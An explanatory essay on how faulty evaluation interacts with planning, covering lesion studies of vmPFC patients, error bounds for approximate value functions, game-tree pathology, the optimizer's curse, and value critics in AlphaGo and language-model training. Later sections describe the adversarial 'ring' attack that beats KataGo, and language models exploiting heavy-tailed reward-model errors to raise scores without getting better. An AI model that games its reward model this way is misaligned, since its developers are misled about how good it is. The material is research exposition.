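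General brain damage probably doesn't explain the poor play. Patients with larger vmPFC lesions had lower ratings, but total lesion size had no detectable relationship with ratings. In the wider group from which nearly all the players came, patients with vmPFC damage and those with other damage also had similar working memory and reasoning scores. However, three of the ten vmPFC patients had damage that reached either the striatum or the upper inner part of the frontal lobes, where the 2002 study found that lesions impair planning.

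### Overlooking a threat

An overlooked feature can count as a failure of planning or of evaluation, depending partly on how one reads the model. Mathematically, it is a failure of evaluation, because overlooking a feature sets its weight in the value function to zero. This makes the evaluator noisy, since a player who misses white's three on one move may see it on the next. Looking further ahead doesn't correct the error, because the weight stays at zero in every position the player considers during that move.

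In a real player the fault could lie earlier. If he never notices white's three, he has the wrong picture of the board and will predict the wrong future, which is a failure of plan generation. If he notices it but it doesn't influence his move, his evaluation has failed. Holton and colleagues consider both kinds of explanation: patients may not direct their attention to what matters, or they may fail to combine everything relevant into one judgement, as some of the studies of artworks and other options with several features suggested. The researchers propose recording eye movements to find out which is right. It would also help to have patients point to every three on the board before they move, because a patient who points to white's three and then ignores it has not overlooked it in the ordinary sense.

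The high drop rate fits the earlier finding that vmPFC patients choose inconsistently between the same two artworks. In both cases a person seems to have reasonable standards but apply them unreliably. Heuristic quality measures only the standards, because it depends on the weights a person generally uses and not on whether he uses them on a particular move. A patient could therefore have perfect heuristic quality and still evaluate many positions badly.

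### A simpler test that could not settle the matter

The same researchers had already given a simpler planning test, the Two-Step task, to 30 vmPFC patients, 19 patients with other damage and 20 healthy people. On each turn, a person chose one of two colours, saw a pair of shapes and chose one of them. Each colour led to its own pair three quarters of the time and to the other colour's pair the rest of the time. One of the four shapes gave a reward 80% of the time and the others about 8%. The best shape changed every 32 turns.

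Suppose a person chooses blue, lands by chance on the pair of shapes that usually follows red, and wins. Someone who repeats whatever was rewarded will choose blue again, while someone who plans will choose red, because red leads to the winning shape more reliably. Researchers can therefore measure planning by checking whether people switch after an unusual transition leads to a win.

The three groups did equally well, but we can learn very little about vmPFC damage from this, because there was no reliable sign of planning in any group, including the healthy people. A task can't show that patients have lost an ability if the comparison group isn't using it either. Everyone slowed down after an unusual transition, so they had noticed how the colours and shapes were connected, but they didn't use this knowledge to choose. Holton and colleagues point out that older people tend to plan less in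 this task and that planning earns little more than repeating what worked. Because the best shape stays the same for 32 turns, a person who only repeats rewarded colours will often settle on the right one anyway.

Holton and colleagues cite another study in which damage to the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, did reduce planning in a Two-Step task. Such patients might complete a double dissociation if they evaluate consequences normally when somebody else works them out. Showing that would require giving both kinds of patient the same tests of planning and evaluation.

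### How values shape the plans a person considers

A faulty evaluator can make a healthy planner look impaired. In the Four-in-a-Row model, the evaluator's scores determine which moves the search drops. Suppose a player has time to follow 81 lines of play. If his scores narrow each turn to the three best moves, he can see four moves ahead (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81). If his scores are so flat that nine moves seem close to the best, he can see only two moves ahead (9 × 9 = 81). His planning depth is halved, even though his effort and his ability to predict what each move leads to are unchanged.

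Holton and colleagues offer other explanations for shallow planning, including damage to a person's internal map of how the task works and steep discounting of later rewards. Of these, only damage to the map would clearly be a fault in plan generation.

People use values to cut their planning short. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, had 46 healthy volunteers move between six boxes on a screen. Each box had two buttons, each leading to a different box, and every move won or lost points. The volunteers had to plan between two and eight moves at a time, and eight moves allow 256 sequences. The largest win was always 140 points, while the largest loss was 140, 100 or 70 points, depending on the group.

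In the group that faced losses of 140, people could safely ignore whatever came after a large loss, because an equally good route always avoided the loss. In the other groups this habit lowered people's scores, most of all where the loss was only 70. Losing 70 and then winning 140 leaves a person 70 points ahead, but someone who stops thinking at the loss sees only −70 and looks for another route.

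A model in which people examined every sequence to the end predicted 77% of their choices. The best model, which predicted 91%, allowed people to stop looking ahead at any point, with a separate probability of stopping after a large loss. It also included an attraction to boxes that had paid well in the past. Forty of the 46 volunteers were more likely to stop after a large loss than after other moves, and this tendency was no weaker in the groups where it was a disadvantage. Huys and colleagues call this pruning and regard it as a reflex.

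An ordinary dislike of losses does not explain why the volunteers avoided the route. They treated a loss as about 1.4 times as important as a win of the same size, so losing 70 and then winning 140 would still feel like a gain (−98 + 140 = +42), and they should have taken it. Huys and colleagues also found that pruning improved the fit of models that already allowed for this dislike. People could accept a large loss for a larger win when the sequence was short, but they tended to miss the same opportunity deep in a long one.

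This resembles one of the roles Damasio gave somatic markers, which were supposed to remove bad options before a person weighed them. It also means that damage to evaluation could either reduce or increase how far a person plans. Someone who reacts too strongly to small losses will abandon good plans early, while someone who doesn't react to large losses will spend time on plans they should have dropped.

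Values also influence which options a person thinks of. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues asked people to imagine that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. Participants had 30 seconds to choose a dinner. They then listed every food that had come to mind and rated how much they generally liked each one and how well it suited the situation.

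Among the 185 people in the analysis, 66% of the foods that came to mind scored above the midpoint for general liking, but only 49% scored above the midpoint for suitability. Of the foods they chose, 85% scored above the midpoint for suitability. People apparently thought of foods they usually enjoy and then picked a suitable one from those.

Morris and colleagues found the same pattern in a more artificial task, so the result is less likely to depend on people's habits with food. People learned that each month of the year was worth between 1 and 12 points. They then had to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, so May was the best answer. The experimenters told them that the points no longer mattered. Months that had been worth more points still came to mind more often, but once a month came to mind, its points had no detectable influence on whether people chose it.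 The effect was small. In the first of these experiments, the odds of thinking of a 12-point month were about 1.4 times the odds of thinking of a 1-point month. In a later version with 1,787 people, the effect appeared when people had won points for the months but not when they had lost points for them.

The arrangement is useful despite such mistakes. Morris and colleagues simulated agents choosing among 1,000 actions. When stored values were an imperfect guide to the present situation, an agent did best by using them to pick 2 to 12 candidates and carefully evaluating only those. Evaluating all 1,000 took too long, and picking candidates at random gave much worse results.

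If vmPFC damage flattens these stored values, the short list will contain worse options. Suppose a town has ten restaurants and only three come to the man's mind. If the best one is no more likely to occur to him than any other, he will leave it out seven times in ten, and then he can't choose it, however well he judges the three. Morris and colleagues mention a 2017 study by Peters, Fellows and Sheldon in which patients with damage to a region important for storing values had trouble generating options. EVR's tests could easily have missed this problem, because a person with flat stored values might produce just as many solutions but not think of the good ones first.

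### What could still be intact

Poor scores on planning tests therefore do not prove that vmPFC damage harms the ability to plan, because some of the trouble could come from faulty evaluation misdirecting the search. The evidence on imagining scenes is the hardest to explain this way, which is a good reason to suspect that some patients have a separate problem constructing possible futures.

"Intact planning" can still mean that the patients use the same method as other people. In 2024 Holton and several of the same colleagues published *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, a study of how people stick to a goal or give it up. For vmPFC patients, other patients and healthy people alike, a model that searches ahead through possible futures described choices better than simpler rules did. The vmPFC patients also chose no more randomly than the others, so the damage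 had not reduced them to acting on impulse or following a simple rule. They were less inclined than the others to persist with a goal for too long, which may even have helped them.

In a stronger sense, planning is intact if a patient could plan as well as anyone when given a sound evaluator. Four-in-a-Row could test this, because a computer can score positions well and show the player those scores as he considers each move. If vmPFC patients then looked as far ahead as other people, their shallow planning would have come from faulty evaluation. If they still stopped after a move or two, or misjudged which position a move would lead to, the damage would have harmed plan generation as well.

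## What happens when a good planner relies on a bad evaluator?

Tests on patients can't fully separate faults in planning from faults in evaluation, but we can separate them in theory by assuming a planner that knows every option and predicts every outcome correctly, then giving it a faulty value function. Computer scientists have worked out how much such an agent can lose and whether more planning helps it.

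### The most that wrong values can cost

Suppose an agent's value estimates are never wrong by more than *e*. At each step it acts greedily, which means that it adds the immediate reward of each action to the discounted estimate for the next state and takes the action with the highest total. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved that this agent loses at most

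2*γe* / (1 − *γ*)

compared with one that always acts optimally, where *γ* is the discount.

To prove this, note that if the agent picks action *b* when *a* is best, *b* must have looked at least as good as *a*. At worst, the agent overrates the state after *b* by *e* and underrates the state after *a* by *e*. Those states are one step away, so the mistake reduces value by at most 2*γe*. The agent might make such a mistake at every step, so the total loss is at most 2*γe* × (1 + *γ* + *γ*² + …), which gives the formula.

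With *γ* = 0.9 and *e* = 1, each mistake loses up to 1.8 points and the total loss is at most 18. If every step earns between 0 and 1 point, no agent can earn more than 10 in total, so a guarantee of losing no more than 18 is useless. If the errors are a tenth as large, the limit drops to a useful 1.8.

Looking further ahead lowers the limit. An agent that plans *h* steps exactly, and uses its estimates only for the states at the end, loses at most

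2*γ*ʰ*e* / (1 − *γ*).

Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this agent behaves like one that looks only one step ahead but has better estimates, which it gets by working back *h* − 1 steps from the end. Each step back multiplies the largest possible error by *γ*. With *h* = 10, the limit falls from 18 to about 7.

*Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) gives a much lower limit, about 1.1 for the same numbers, because it uses 1 − *γ*ʰ in place of 1 − *γ*. The limit holds for an agent that carries out all ten steps before planning again, but most planners replan after each step and can lose more than this.

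Suppose a man has a toothache. Treatment is free and painless, and he loses 1.6 points for each day he delays. He plans two days ahead. His evaluator makes two errors of size 1: it overrates having just been treated and underrates having been treated the day before. If he goes today, his plan ends a day after the treatment, and he scores it at 0.81 × (−1) = −0.81. If he goes tomorrow, it ends just after the treatment, and he scores it at −1.6 + 0.81 × 1 = −0.79. He therefore decides to go tomorrow. The next day he makes the same comparison and puts it off again, so he never goes, and he loses 16 points in all. For two-step planning, the lower formula would limit the loss to 8.5, and the higher one limits it to 16.2. He decides every morning to wait another day, though an observer might think that, like EVR, he can't decide.

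If this man had planned only one day ahead, he would have gone to the dentist at once, because the better plan would have ended at "just treated". Planning two days ahead instead of one lowers the limit on his loss from 18 to 16.2 but raises his actual loss from 0 to 16. The formulas limit how large the loss can be, but they don't imply that each extra step of planning will help.

The limits above also assume that the evaluator stays fixed. Many agents repeatedly re-estimate their values from their own behavior and adjust their behavior to match. If each round of estimates can be wrong by 1, the one-step limit quoted in *TD-M(PC)^2* (2025) is 180. With ten steps of exact lookahead, the analysis in *The Role of Lookahead and Approximate Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) implies a limit of about 11. Planning ahead protects a learning agent much more than a fixed one because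 it stops errors from building up from one round to the next.

### What the bound leaves out

The number *e* is the largest error in any state, and it can be a poor measure of harm. An evaluator that adds ten points to every state's correct value has *e* = 10, but the agent still makes perfect choices. Calculating *e* directly also requires knowing the correct values. Singh and Yee instead check how far each estimate differs from the one the agent gets by looking a step ahead. If the largest difference is *d*, then *e* is at most *d* / (1 − *γ*). With *γ* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.1, *e* could be as large as 1.

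An agent can also fail completely while its loss is small. If its only aim is to reach a goal worth 1 point that is 50 steps away, then at *γ* = 0.9 the goal is worth about 0.005 at the start, so an agent that never reaches it loses only that much.

The most important assumption is that the agent has a correct model of the world, meaning that it knows the reward for each action and the probability of each outcome. Singh and Yee show that if its estimates of immediate rewards can also be wrong by up to *c*, the one-step limit rises to (2*γe* + 2*c*) / (1 − *γ*). Reward errors of up to half a point would raise the limit from 18 to 28.

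Wrong predictions are worse for an agent that plans far ahead, because they compound. If each predicted step is right 98% of the time, a ten-step prediction is right 82% of the time and a fifty-step prediction 36%. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots, 2020) analysed agents whose model and values are both wrong, and found that a longer planning horizon reduces the harm from wrong values but increases the harm from a wrong model. In one example, a robot whose model assumes that objects don't roll when pushed keeps over-correcting and eventually pushes the object off the table. The best horizon depends on the size of each error, which the designer usually doesn't know.

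### When deeper search makes play worse

Game-playing programs normally have a perfect model, since the rules of the game are known. A standard program searches much like the Four-in-a-Row model, but it looks a fixed number of moves ahead along every line, a procedure called minimax. Chess programs that searched deeper played better, and most people assumed this was true in general. Around 1980, Don Beal and Dana Nau independently found games in which deeper search does not improve play.

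Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018) show in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* how one step of search can increase error. Suppose each player has two moves and the evaluator calls every position a win or a loss, with a 10% chance of being wrong each time. If both moves lose, the search recognises the loss only if the evaluator is right about both, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so the error rate almost doubles to 19%. If one move wins and the other loses, the error rate falls slightly to 9%, because the search misses the win only if the evaluator is wrong about the winning move and right about the losing one (0.1 × 0.9). If both moves win, the error rate drops to 1%.

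Now suppose that winning players always have exactly one winning move. Repeating the same arithmetic level by level shows how often a winning player would choose correctly:

| Moves searched | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 90% | 86% | 77% | 67% | 59% | 53% |

A coin toss would be right 50% of the time. In *Pathology on Game Trees*, Nau (1980) proved that choices become random in this way for almost every evaluator of this kind, in an infinite class of regular game trees. This happens because more and more options end up with the same score, so the program has to guess between them. The exception is a search that reaches the end of the game, where the program can read off the result without the evaluator.

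Chess avoids this problem partly because its positions change gradually. A player who is far ahead will usually still be ahead after any sensible move, so neighbouring positions have similar values. Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, tested this explanation with two versions of an artificial game. The players take turns cutting a board into strips and keeping one strip, until a single square is left and its value decides the winner. In one version, the squares had random values, while in the other, Nau set the values so that nearby positions tended to be similarly strong. The evaluator counted the squares that favoured each player.

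With five strips to choose from and six moves left, searching four moves ahead instead of one lowered the share of correct choices from 64% to 58% in the random version but raised it from 97.2% to 99.9% in the version with similar neighbours. The number of options also mattered. With two strips and five moves left, searching three moves ahead instead of one raised the share from 84% to 89% even in the random version.

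*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) summarises later work that found three conditions that make the problem worse: many possible moves, neighbouring positions with unrelated values, and an evaluator with only a few different scores. The last is a form of flatness, because such an evaluator gives many positions the same score. A better evaluator can sometimes remove the problem, as one did for the strip-cutting game in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (2013).

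Looking ahead sometimes hurts in real games too. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) found such situations in two chess endgames, the African board game kalah and the 8-puzzle, where a single player slides numbered tiles into order. Zuckerman and colleagues report rates of 5.5% to 9.2% of positions in the chess endgames and 19.7% in the puzzle. Kalah, modified to give players enough options, was the first real game in which the problem appeared throughout. Zuckerman and colleagues also mention a study that found some degree of the problem in over 90% of cases in pathfinding, where a program looks for a route across a map.

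Wrong scores don't always lead to wrong moves, however. In the chess endgame of king and rook against king, Sadikov and colleagues found that deeper search could make the scores less accurate but the choice of move more accurate. The errors shifted all the scores in roughly the same direction, so their order stayed the same, as it would if ten points were added to every score.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

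Besides looking further ahead, the planner can use extra effort to compare more plans. The plan with the highest score is likely to be good, but the evaluator is also likely to have overrated it.

Suppose a planner chooses the highest-scoring of 100 plans. The plans' true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the evaluator's errors follow an identical, independent bell curve. Each score is the true value plus the error, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen plan scores about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.5. True value and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so a plan's true value is on average half its score, or about 1.8 for the chosen plan.

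With 1,000 plans, the best score is about 4.6 and that plan's true value is about 2.3. Comparing ten times as many plans has raised the true value by half a point, but it has also raised the overestimate from 1.8 to 2.3. A perfect evaluator would have found a plan worth 2.5 among 100 and one worth 3.2 among 1,000, so this noisy one gets about 71% of the possible benefit however many plans the agent compares.

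Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, named this effect and pointed out that it doesn't require a biased evaluator. Each score is right on average before the choice, but picking the highest one makes disappointment likely. With three options truly worth 0 and errors of standard deviation 1, the winner's score averages 0.85. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their figures for options that differ in value. As the gap between options grows from 0 to 1 and then 2, the expected disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.54 and then 0.21, while the chance of picking the best option rises from 33% to 73% and then 92%.

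An agent can be disappointed without having chosen badly. When all three options are worth 0, the agent is disappointed by 0.85 but has lost nothing, because no option was better. The overestimate does harm when the agent acts on the score itself, for example by giving up something worth 3 for a plan that scored 3.5 but is worth 1.8.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which shrinks each score toward what is typical for plans of that kind. In the example above, the agent should halve every score. This doesn't change which plan it picks, because all the scores are equally reliable, but the correction can change the choice when reliability varies. A plan that scores 4 with an error variance of 1 is worth about 4 × 1/(1 + 1) = 2. A plan that scores 3 with an error variance of 0.25 is worth about 3 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 2.4, so the agent should choose the lower-scoring plan.

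### Errors too large to average out

More search kept helping in that example because very large errors were very rare. On a bell curve, an error of 6 is so unlikely that a plan scoring 6 is probably good as well as lucky. Some distributions, such as those of financial returns, have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common. If the evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score usually comes almost entirely from a very large error.

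The table compares bell-curve errors with errors from Student's *t*-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed distribution. The *t*-distribution's ordinary errors are also somewhat larger, but the important difference is how the figures in each column change. The heavy-tailed figures are approximate.

| Plans compared | Bell-curve errors: best score | True value | Heavy-tailed errors: best score | True value |
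|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 3 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 7 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 14 | 0.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 140 | 0.03 |

An agent with heavy-tailed evaluation errors does better choosing among ten plans than among a million. With a million, it picks a plan that it rates very highly but that is worth about the same as one chosen at random.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) is named after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It proves two general results for evaluators whose errors are unrelated to a plan's true value. If the errors are heavy-tailed and true value has lighter tails, insisting on higher and higher scores eventually gives plans no better than average. If the errors have light enough tails and true value has no upper limit, insisting on higher scores gives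 better and better plans without limit.

Kwa and colleagues mainly study language models trained against a reward model. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by KL divergence, which increases as the two models differ more in how likely they are to give each answer. They hope that a model that stays close to the original will not learn to give the answers the reward model overrates most. Kwa and colleagues show that this can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose a model changes only one answer in 1,000, and the reward model overrates that answer by 10,000 points. The average score rises by 10, but no answer is better than before. With heavy enough tails, the model can make the average score as high as it likes with almost no penalty.

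Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models behave this way by scoring tens of thousands of random or generated texts and by searching directly for texts with extreme scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. Other researchers have measured over-optimisation in small reward models, where true quality falls as the score rises, even though light tails alone would suggest that more optimisation is safe. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because the errors are related to true quality.

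They give an example of how this could happen. Plans of middling true value, between −1 and 1, get bell-curve errors with a variance of 4, while all other plans are scored exactly. Every score is right on average and no tail is heavy. But a score above 5 is more than ten thousand times as likely to come from a middling plan with a lucky error as from an excellent plan. However high a score the agent insists on, the average true value of what it gets never rises much above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but with these numbers it is 1, the top of the middling range.)

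### Errors that a planner can find

The man from the first example, who overrates restaurants with queues, makes this kind of error. Suppose one restaurant in a hundred has a queue and all of those are bad. If he thinks of ten restaurants, there is about a 10% chance that at least one has a queue. With a hundred restaurants the chance is 63%, and with a thousand it is almost 100%.

Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021), in *Improve Agents without Retraining*, found the same problem in agents that play Atari games. They took agents that already played at a superhuman level and let them look ahead with an exact copy of the game, so every prediction was correct. In many games the scores fell, sometimes to the level of random play, and looking just one step ahead lowered them most.

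In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to hit a ball. At one point the ball was dropping and the correct move was left, which the agent's original estimates favoured. But when the agent looked one step ahead, it gave the state after moving left the lowest score. That score was reasonable, because the agent was about to lose. The other moves led to states the agent had rarely visited in training, and it overrated them, so it moved right. Across Breakout, the agent that looked ahead chose the same move as the original agent in only 18% of states.

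A trained agent mostly sees the results of its own usual choices, so its estimates are most accurate there. Search takes it to unfamiliar states, where the estimates are noisier, and choosing the option with the highest estimate then favours the noisiest ones. This is the optimizer's curse with unequal errors. Hallak and colleagues corrected it by lowering the estimates for unfamiliar options by the extra overestimate expected from the noise. With this correction, deeper search raised the agents' scores, in several games to more than double what they had achieved without search.

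### Scores that are right but nearly equal

As in the restaurant example, scores that barely differ do no harm to an agent that always picks the highest-scoring option, as long as the scores are in the right order. But they can slow an agent that is still learning from them.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) analyses this problem in language models. In the usual training method, a reward model scores the language model's answers, and training makes above-average answers more likely in proportion to how far their scores exceed the average. If all the answers get nearly the same score, each round of training changes almost nothing. Reward variance is the average squared distance between the scores and their mean, taken over the answers the language model currently gives. The paper proves that when this variance is low, both the score and the true quality of the answers rise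 slowly.

A less accurate reward model can therefore improve a language model faster at first, even though people usually judge reward models by their accuracy, meaning how often they rank two answers correctly. Suppose a language model gives answers A, B and C equally often, and their true values are 10, 9 and 0. One reward model scores them 0.2, 0.1 and 0, which is the right order. Another scores them 9, 10 and 0, which reverses A and B. At the start of training, true quality rises about 60 times as fast with the second reward model, because it strongly discourages C. The first would eventually produce better answers, since it leads to A while the second leads to B, but training may stop long before then.

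Which reward model is better also depends on the language model. If the language model has already stopped giving answer C, the second reward model has little left to correct, and it pushes the language model from A toward B. Multiplying the first reward model's scores by 20 would solve the problem in this example, but in practice it would also magnify any noise in them.

A planner can therefore get better, stop improving or get worse as it plans more, depending on what is wrong with its evaluator:

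| Fault in the evaluator | Comparing more plans | Looking further ahead with a correct model |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the same amount to every score | Choices stay correct | Choices stay correct |
| Flat but correctly ordered | Choices improve if the agent takes the top score; it may never choose if it waits for a clear lead | Known rewards can separate the options; a coarse evaluator can produce more ties |
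| Noisy, with light-tailed errors unrelated to true value | True value keeps rising, and so does the overestimate | Usually helps; can hurt when there are many moves and neighbouring states have unrelated values |
| Noisy, with heavy-tailed errors | True value rises at first, then falls back to average | Distant errors count for less, but the agent has more of them to choose from |
| Overrates something that bad plans have | Choices get worse once the list includes such a plan | The error remains until the search reaches the bad consequences |

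## What happens when the value estimates inside an AI agent are removed or wrong?

The formulas for faulty evaluators assume an ideal planner. Real programs are not ideal planners, but researchers can remove their value estimates, or replace them with better ones, and measure what changes.

### Switching off parts of AlphaGo

An early example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that in 2015 became the first to beat a professional at full-sized Go. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe its three main parts. A policy network, trained on about 30 million positions from human games, suggests moves. A value network estimates who will win from a given position. Rollouts also estimate this, by using a fast, crude move-picker to play the game to the end.

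The search explores moves that have scored well so far, with a bonus for moves that the policy network likes and the search has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, it scores it as

*V* = (1 − *λ*) × value network's estimate + *λ* × rollout result,

where a win counts as 1, a loss as −1, and *λ* is 0.5. If the value network gives 0.4 and the rollout ends in a loss, the score is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.3. So the policy network does much of the plan generation, while the value network and the rollouts do the evaluation.

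Silver and colleagues held a tournament between versions of AlphaGo with different parts missing. They rated the versions on the Elo scale, on which a player with a 230-point lead wins about 79% of games.

| Parts in use | Rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and rollouts | 2,890 |
| Policy network and rollouts | 2,416 |
| Policy network and value network | 2,177 |
| Value network and rollouts | 2,077 |
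| Value network only | 1,655 |
| Policy network only, without search | 1,517 |
| Rollouts only | 1,457 |

Removing the value network lowered AlphaGo's rating by 474 points, which still left it well ahead of the best commercial program, rated 1,929. Removing the policy network lowered it by 813 points. AlphaGo had two evaluators, the value network and rollouts, and each could partly make up for the loss of the other, so the smaller drop doesn't show that evaluation matters less than generation. The value network estimates how a game between strong players would end, while a rollout gives the exact result of a game between weak ones. Because the two methods make different errors, averaging their results improves the evaluation.

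Every version that searched had at least one evaluator, because the search needs scores to choose which moves to explore. With both evaluators removed, AlphaGo played the move to which its policy network gave the highest probability. It still had a higher rating than Pachi, a program that simulated 400,000 games per move. A well-trained actor can evidently work without an evaluator, though not nearly as well as with one. AlphaGo's rating fell from 2,890 to 1,517, but it had lost search as well as evaluation, so the tournament doesn't show how much of the fall came from each.

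These tests also differ from simple damage. When Silver and colleagues removed one network, they gave its processors to the other. When they removed the policy network, they also replaced it with a simpler move predictor.

Silver and colleagues also found that further training by self-play made the policy network a much better player, but a worse source of suggestions for the search. They think this is because human experts choose from a wider range of promising moves, while the retrained network concentrated on a single best one. If an agent has a good evaluator, its generator can propose some bad moves, as long as it also proposes the good ones.

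### KataGo's blind spot

KataGo is a later, open-source Go program in which one neural network both suggests moves and scores positions. It plays far better than any human, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack that beats it almost every time. The attacking program gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo underestimates the danger until it is too late to save the stones. The attacking program itself loses to human amateurs.

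KataGo's search is measured in visits, each of which is one pass through the tree of possible moves. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 64 visits are enough for superhuman play. The attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo used one visit per move, and 973 of 1,000 when it used 4,096.

Tseng and colleagues examined three defences. KataGo's developer had already introduced the first, starting a small share of its training games from hand-made ring positions. For the second, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo through nine rounds against an attacker that kept adapting. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from the type KataGo uses. They then trained new attackers against each defence.

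| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Hand-made positions (December 2023) | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions (December 2023) | "Gift" attack, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
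| Nine rounds of training | New ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | The same new ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

More search helped in every case, and it stopped one attack almost completely. But KataGo still lost more than half its games to the larger ring, even when it searched about a thousand times as much as it needs to for superhuman play. Until the search reaches positions that the network scores correctly, the lines being compared contain the same misjudged ring, so their scores don't favor the move that would save KataGo.

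The defences worked against attacks that stayed the same. After the developer added the hand-made positions, the original attacker won only 118 of 2,000 games at one visit and none of 400 at 600 visits. But KataGo had learned to handle only particular rings. A slight change in the ring's size or in the stones inside it, which a human player would hardly notice, was enough to beat it again. The new ring attack in the table took less than 5% of the computing power used to train its victim.

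The vision transformer lost too, so the type of network is probably not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is. A program that practises only against itself faces an opponent that shares its blind spot and so never exploits the mistake.

KataGo's evaluator is very accurate on average, and its blind spot would seldom matter in ordinary games. But the attackers could query its network as often as they liked and train against the outputs. Under those conditions, the largest error, which the formulas for wrong values use, predicts the agent's losses better than the average error does.

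### Critics that cannot rank the next step

Most language models don't search through a tree of moves as AlphaGo does. They usually meet a value function only in training, as the critic in a method such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). When PPO trains a model on mathematics problems, it works like this:

1. The language model writes an answer, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.
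2. A critic, usually a second language model altered to output a single number, estimates the expected reward after each token. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, this is the chance that the answer will turn out right.
3. A program checks the final answer and gives the reward.
4. Each token gets an advantage, the critic's measure of how far that token raised or lowered the expected reward.
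5. Training makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative ones less likely. It also moves the critic's estimates toward the actual results.

If the critic estimates the chance of success at 0.4 before a line of algebra and 0.7 after it, that line has an advantage of 0.3. A good critic can therefore distinguish the line that solved the problem from the others.

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, tested whether critics can identify the best next step in a language model's answer. They took partial answers to competition problems, had the model finish each one 256 times, and used the share of correct endings as the true value. Then they sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic scored the best one highest. For most of training, the critic did little better than the 20% expected from guessing.

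However, the critic did well on the usual measure, explained variance, which is the share of the variation in results that its estimates account for. It scored between 0.7 and 0.9. Both findings can be true. Suppose half the problems are easy, with a 95% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. A critic that can only tell easy problems from hard ones is accurate across problems, with an explained variance of 0.81. But in the terms used for the restaurants, it is flat within each problem. It gives all five next steps the same score, so its choice among them is a guess.

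Some of the five steps were probably almost equally good, since Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps barely change the chance of success. An estimate based on 256 endings can still be off by about 0.03, so luck sometimes determined which step counted as best. That can't be the whole explanation, because another method ranked the same kinds of steps well.

That method, VinePPO, discards the critic. At each step, the language model writes nine endings, and the share that are correct becomes the value estimate. If three of nine endings are correct before a step and six of nine after it, the step's advantage is 6/9 − 3/9 = 0.33. Nine endings give a noisy estimate, typically off by about 0.17 when the true chance is one half, but the errors aren't biased towards any particular kind of step. The critic, in contrast, often rated hopeless partial answers as promising, and it became less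 accurate as an answer went on. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that it had memorised how solutions begin and couldn't judge the more varied later steps.

Since VinePPO left the rest of PPO unchanged, the comparison shows the effect of a better evaluator. The language models trained with VinePPO were more accurate on both sets of problems. They reached PPO's best accuracy with one-ninth to one-third as many training steps and in less total time, even though writing the extra endings made each step up to five times slower.

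### Training without a critic

A cheaper alternative is to stop judging individual steps. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same question and compares their rewards. The advantage of answer *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question, just as it would from a reward model that gave every answer the same score.

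GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) points out that a step that finds the right lemma (an intermediate result in a proof) therefore gets the same credit as words that are there only for grammar. A wrong step in a correct answer gets credit too. Over many answers these errors tend to cancel out, because useful steps appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones. GRPO often performs well for this reason, and because the critic it leaves out contributed so little. But VinePPO outperformed both GRPO and PPO in tests by Kazemnejad and colleagues, so judging individual steps is worthwhile when the judgements are good.

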